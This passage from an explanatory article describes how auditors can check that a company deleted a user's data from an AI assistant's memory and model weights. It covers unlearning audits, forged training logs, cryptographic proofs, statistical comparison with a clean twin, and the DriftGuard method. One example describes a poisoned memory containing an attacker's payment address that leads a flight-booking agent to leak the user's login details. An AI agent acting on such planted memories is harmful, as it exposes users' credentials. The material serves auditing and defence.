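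An audit needs more or fewer kinds of question depending on why the information is still there. In *AfterDeleteBench*, the information was in the text the model was reading, and 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came from the first question. An agent that has only been told to forget something needs to be asked a wider range of questions, including some about those instructions. An auditor with access to the memory store should also give the surviving records directly to a model, as Zhang and colleagues did, in case the agent's search missed them.

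### Testing for her text in a model

To check deletion from a model's weights, auditors can use membership inference, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. Models tend to predict text they trained on with unusual confidence, but confidence alone is misleading because any model would find a phrase like "yes or no" easy to predict. In stronger versions of the test, auditors train some models with the text and others without it, then assess which group the model in question resembles.

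Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use this idea to test unlearning methods:

1. The auditor sets aside several batches of data.
2. It picks half of them at random, trains a model on those and the main dataset, and then applies the unlearning method to the batches it picked.
3. It looks only at the finished model and guesses which batches the model had trained on. It can skip batches it is unsure about.
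4. It repeats the process with new random choices.

If the unlearning works, the guesses are right about half the time. The better the guesses, the higher the minimum the auditor can establish for ε. Here ε works as it does in differential privacy, but it limits the difference between unlearning the data and training without them. Methods with a mathematical guarantee produced very small minimums. Gradient ascent and other methods without one often produced minimums above 50 or 60, which are too high for any guarantee of practical value.

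This test can disprove a claim but can't prove it, because a small minimum means only that this auditor found no contradiction. It also requires a lot of access, because the auditor must run training and unlearning repeatedly and know the starting weights and the order of the data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried it on a set of images and on Shakespeare's text, settings very different from a commercial assistant. Dana would learn that a method tends to work, but not whether it worked on her data.

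*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) notes that an auditor normally has no retrained model to compare with, because a provider that had one could simply use it. The paper instead proposes testing the model's outputs for statistical independence, which doesn't require a retrained model.

### Why the weights can't prove it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even complete access to a model's weights isn't enough to verify deletion, because different data can produce the same model.

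Training usually changes each weight by the average of the changes that a small batch of examples would make individually. If one example would raise a weight by 2 and another by 6, the weight rises by 4. Two examples that would raise it by 3 and 5 have the same effect, so nobody can tell from the weight which pair the developer used. A match across billions of weights is much harder to find, but Thudi and colleagues proved that, for any margin of error an auditor allows, some datasets with no examples in common can produce weights that match within that margin at every training step.

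One analogy compares training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from many friends. Suppose two friends lent identical bricks and one wants hers back. If the other friend's brick is still unused, the builder can give her that one and leave the castle alone. This seems fair, as does keeping the office's rule if enough of Dana's colleagues asked for it independently. But the castle would look the same if the builder painted a different brick to look like hers, so inspecting the castle can't reveal whether the builder did this.

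A training log has a similar weakness. The developer records the data and weights at each step so that a verifier can repeat some of the steps, but the log shows only that the recorded data could have produced those weights. In general, a company can pass such checks without removing the data. However, *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries leave errors much larger than the normal differences between computers, so a strict verifier could catch them.

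Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the company ran a particular procedure, and only if the company designed that procedure for outside inspection. This fits the counterfactual standard, which concerns the model that training without Dana's data would have produced, not every model it could have produced. The argument also means that if a model is brisk, no one can blame Dana's conversations on the basis of its weights alone.

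### Proving that the procedure ran

An auditor could supervise a retraining in person but would still have to trust the provider's machines. Two technologies reduce the need for trust:

- **Hardware attestation** runs the training code in an isolated part of a chip, which then signs a statement of what it ran. The isolation is meant to hold even if someone has taken over the rest of the computer.
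- **A zero-knowledge proof** is a mathematical proof that the provider carried out a computation correctly. Anyone can check it without seeing the data.

*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) warns that cryptographic proofs become large and slow for big models, and that most isolated chip areas have too little memory for such models. Some newer graphics processors offer similar isolation with much more memory, which should ease the memory problem. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof of unlearning that also resists forged training records, but leaves approximate methods to future work. *ZK-APEX* (2025) applies such proofs to approximate unlearning in personalised models.

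Both technologies can show that a particular program ran on a particular dataset, but not that the dataset is free of Dana's words. Omar may have pasted some into his own chats, so someone still has to search the data for them. The technologies also don't show that the model now answering Omar is the retrained one. The provider could publish a digital fingerprint of the new weights for an auditor to compare with the model in service. Thudi and colleagues expect verification to be too expensive for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator could bear the cost.

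### Comparing the assistant with a twin

To find out whether the assistant's values have changed back, the auditor needs to compare it with a twin that never had the deleted data. The company can approximate this twin by replaying the assistant's history without that data. Both agents should run on the same model version, with the same tools and instructions, and receive the same tasks.

Some tasks should resemble the ones Dana complained about. Others should cover subjects she never raised, because a change in values affects many kinds of tasks. Where possible, the auditor should count specific choices, such as whether the assistant tells Omar to ring the supplier, rather than have a judge model rate the responses, because a judge model adds its own errors.

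The auditor should also test a copy of the assistant from before the deletion. If the test can't distinguish that copy from the twin, it isn't sensitive enough to show anything about the cleaned version. Yao and colleagues had a control of this kind. Their statistical tests couldn't distinguish selective replay from a full reset, but did detect a difference when they rebuilt the session with a cruder method.

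### How many trials it takes

Suppose the twin avoids a provider 32 per cent of the time, as in Yao and colleagues' experiment, and the auditor wants to know whether the cleaned assistant avoids it more often. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of trials needed for each agent is then about:

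n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two agents' true rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 32 and 42 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2176 + 0.2436) ÷ 0.01, or about 360.

| Cleaned assistant's true rate | Difference from the twin's 32% | Trials per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 25 points | 60 |
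| 42% | 10 points | 360 |
| 37% | 5 points | 1,400 |
| 34% | 2 points | 8,700 |

Halving the difference a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Yao and colleagues ran 60 trials per agent, which was plenty to distinguish 80 or 100 per cent from 32 per cent. If the trials were independent, a test of that size would detect a ten-point difference only about one time in five.

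Small differences can still matter. If the assistant makes 5,000 such choices a year, a difference of two percentage points changes about 100 of them.

These figures hold only if every trial is independent. Running one invoice 8,700 times would measure the assistant's behaviour on that invoice very precisely but reveal little about its values. The auditor needs many different tasks, and if answers to similar tasks tend to agree, it needs more trials than the formula gives. Giving both agents the same tasks and comparing their answers task by task can reduce the number of trials needed.

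Testing many values at once also creates false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 separate tests at the 5 per cent level and nothing has changed, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to show a difference. The auditor should therefore choose the main test in advance or apply a stricter threshold to every test.

### Finding no difference

Suppose an auditor runs 60 trials on each agent, and both avoid the provider 19 times. The rates are identical, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends from about −17 to +17 percentage points, so the deleted preference could still be adding 15 points to the assistant's rate. Small tests often miss real differences, which makes "no significant difference" a weak basis for telling Dana that the behaviour is back to what it was.

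An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the company. Before the trials, the auditor sets a margin, the largest acceptable difference between the agents. If the margin is five points, the test starts by assuming that the agents differ by at least that much, and the company passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. This means the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −5 and +5.

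If both agents' true rate of avoiding the provider is 32 per cent, an equivalence test with 80 per cent power needs about 370 trials per agent to show that their rates differ by less than ten percentage points, 1,500 for five points and 9,300 for two. Yao and colleagues leave such a test of their own method to future work.

The right margin depends on the task, and statistics can't determine it. A two-point margin may be too wide for warnings about fraudulent invoices, while ten points may be fine for the length of an email. The auditor must set the margin in advance so that the company can't choose one to fit its results. A pass applies only to the kinds of task tested.

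### Tracing a decision to one memory

If the cleaned assistant still differs from the twin, the company needs to find out which memory is responsible. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, do this by changing one memory at a time. They stop an agent just before it acts and have a language model rewrite one of the memories it has retrieved, removing any suspect instruction but keeping the useful facts. They then let the original and altered versions continue from the same point and check whether:

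- the agent's next action changes
- an attack that had succeeded now fails
- a breach of policy disappears
- a task that had failed now succeeds

They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result.

In one example, an agent books a flight using five memories. One looks suspicious but has no effect, while another contains an attacker's payment address but looks routine. Only changing the routine-looking memory stops the agent from leaking the user's login details, so an auditor who only read the memories could easily have blamed the wrong one.

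Testing every memory this way is slow, so Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict the results. This was about 20 times faster than running the comparisons. When set to flag 10 per cent of harmless memories, the model caught 48 to 73 per cent of the harmful ones, depending on the agent and the test set. The best general-purpose model they tried caught 33 to 56 per cent.

Even so, most of the memories the model flags can be harmless when harmful ones are rare. In one test set, about 4 per cent of the memories were harmful, and the model detected 55 per cent of them. At that setting, about four in five flagged memories would be harmless. A flag is a reason to investigate a memory, but it does not prove that the memory caused a decision.

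The method would also be poor at detecting Dana's influence. Pan and colleagues tested it on attacks, whereas she only asked for short answers. It changes one memory at a time, so it could miss the combined effect of her many similar notes if no single note makes a difference, as could other tests that remove one passage. An auditor could rewrite all the notes at once to see whether they matter as a group, but would still need a provenance graph to show that they came from Dana.

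### When the evidence contains the data

The records that would prove the deletion often contain what Dana asked the company to erase. The replay log and the old copy of the assistant both hold her contribution, and the provenance graph shows which memories came from her. Even LinEra leaves the sizes and creation times of deleted items visible. If Dana was the only person who worked on Sundays, the times alone could identify her. The company's duty to show that it complied is a reason to keep some evidence, but it doesn't justify keeping all her messages indefinitely.

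The company could avoid much of the conflict by testing before it finishes the deletion. It would take the old assistant out of service, build the clean one, and compare the two. Then it would destroy the old assistant and the log, and keep only the results. The GDPR's one-month deadline leaves time for this if the company has prepared. But nobody could repeat the test if Dana later disputed it.

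Sealed logs would allow a later check. The company could encrypt the log and give the key to an outside party, who would release it only in a dispute. *AfterDeleteBench* does something similar on a small scale. It uses a secret key to make a fingerprint of the deleted text and keeps the fingerprint where the auditor can't reach it. People can often guess a short text, but without the key they can't check their guesses against the fingerprint. If the company can still link a sealed log or fingerprint to Dana, however, it is holding her personal data and needs a legal ground for doing so.

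A short retention period reduces the risk but also limits Dana's chance to object. If the company destroys the log after 90 days and a regulator takes a year to reach her complaint, the regulator will have only the company's account of what happened.

Tests on synthetic users avoid the conflict because they contain no real person's data. An auditor could create a fictional office in which one employee spends months demanding quick answers, have the company delete that employee's contribution, and compare the resulting agent with a twin that never had it. The auditor could keep and publish every log, and repeat the test after each software update. However, the invented histories may be unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues, who also used invented histories, note that only studies of deployed systems can show how often the patterns they built occur naturally.

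The company could test its deletion procedure on synthetic users and, for each real request, keep only a short receipt listing the date, the software version and the data stores covered. Dana would then have evidence that the procedure works on users like her and a record that the company ran it on her data. She would still have to trust that the receipt was accurate, unless an auditor had watched the procedure run or the company had kept a sealed log that someone could open to check.
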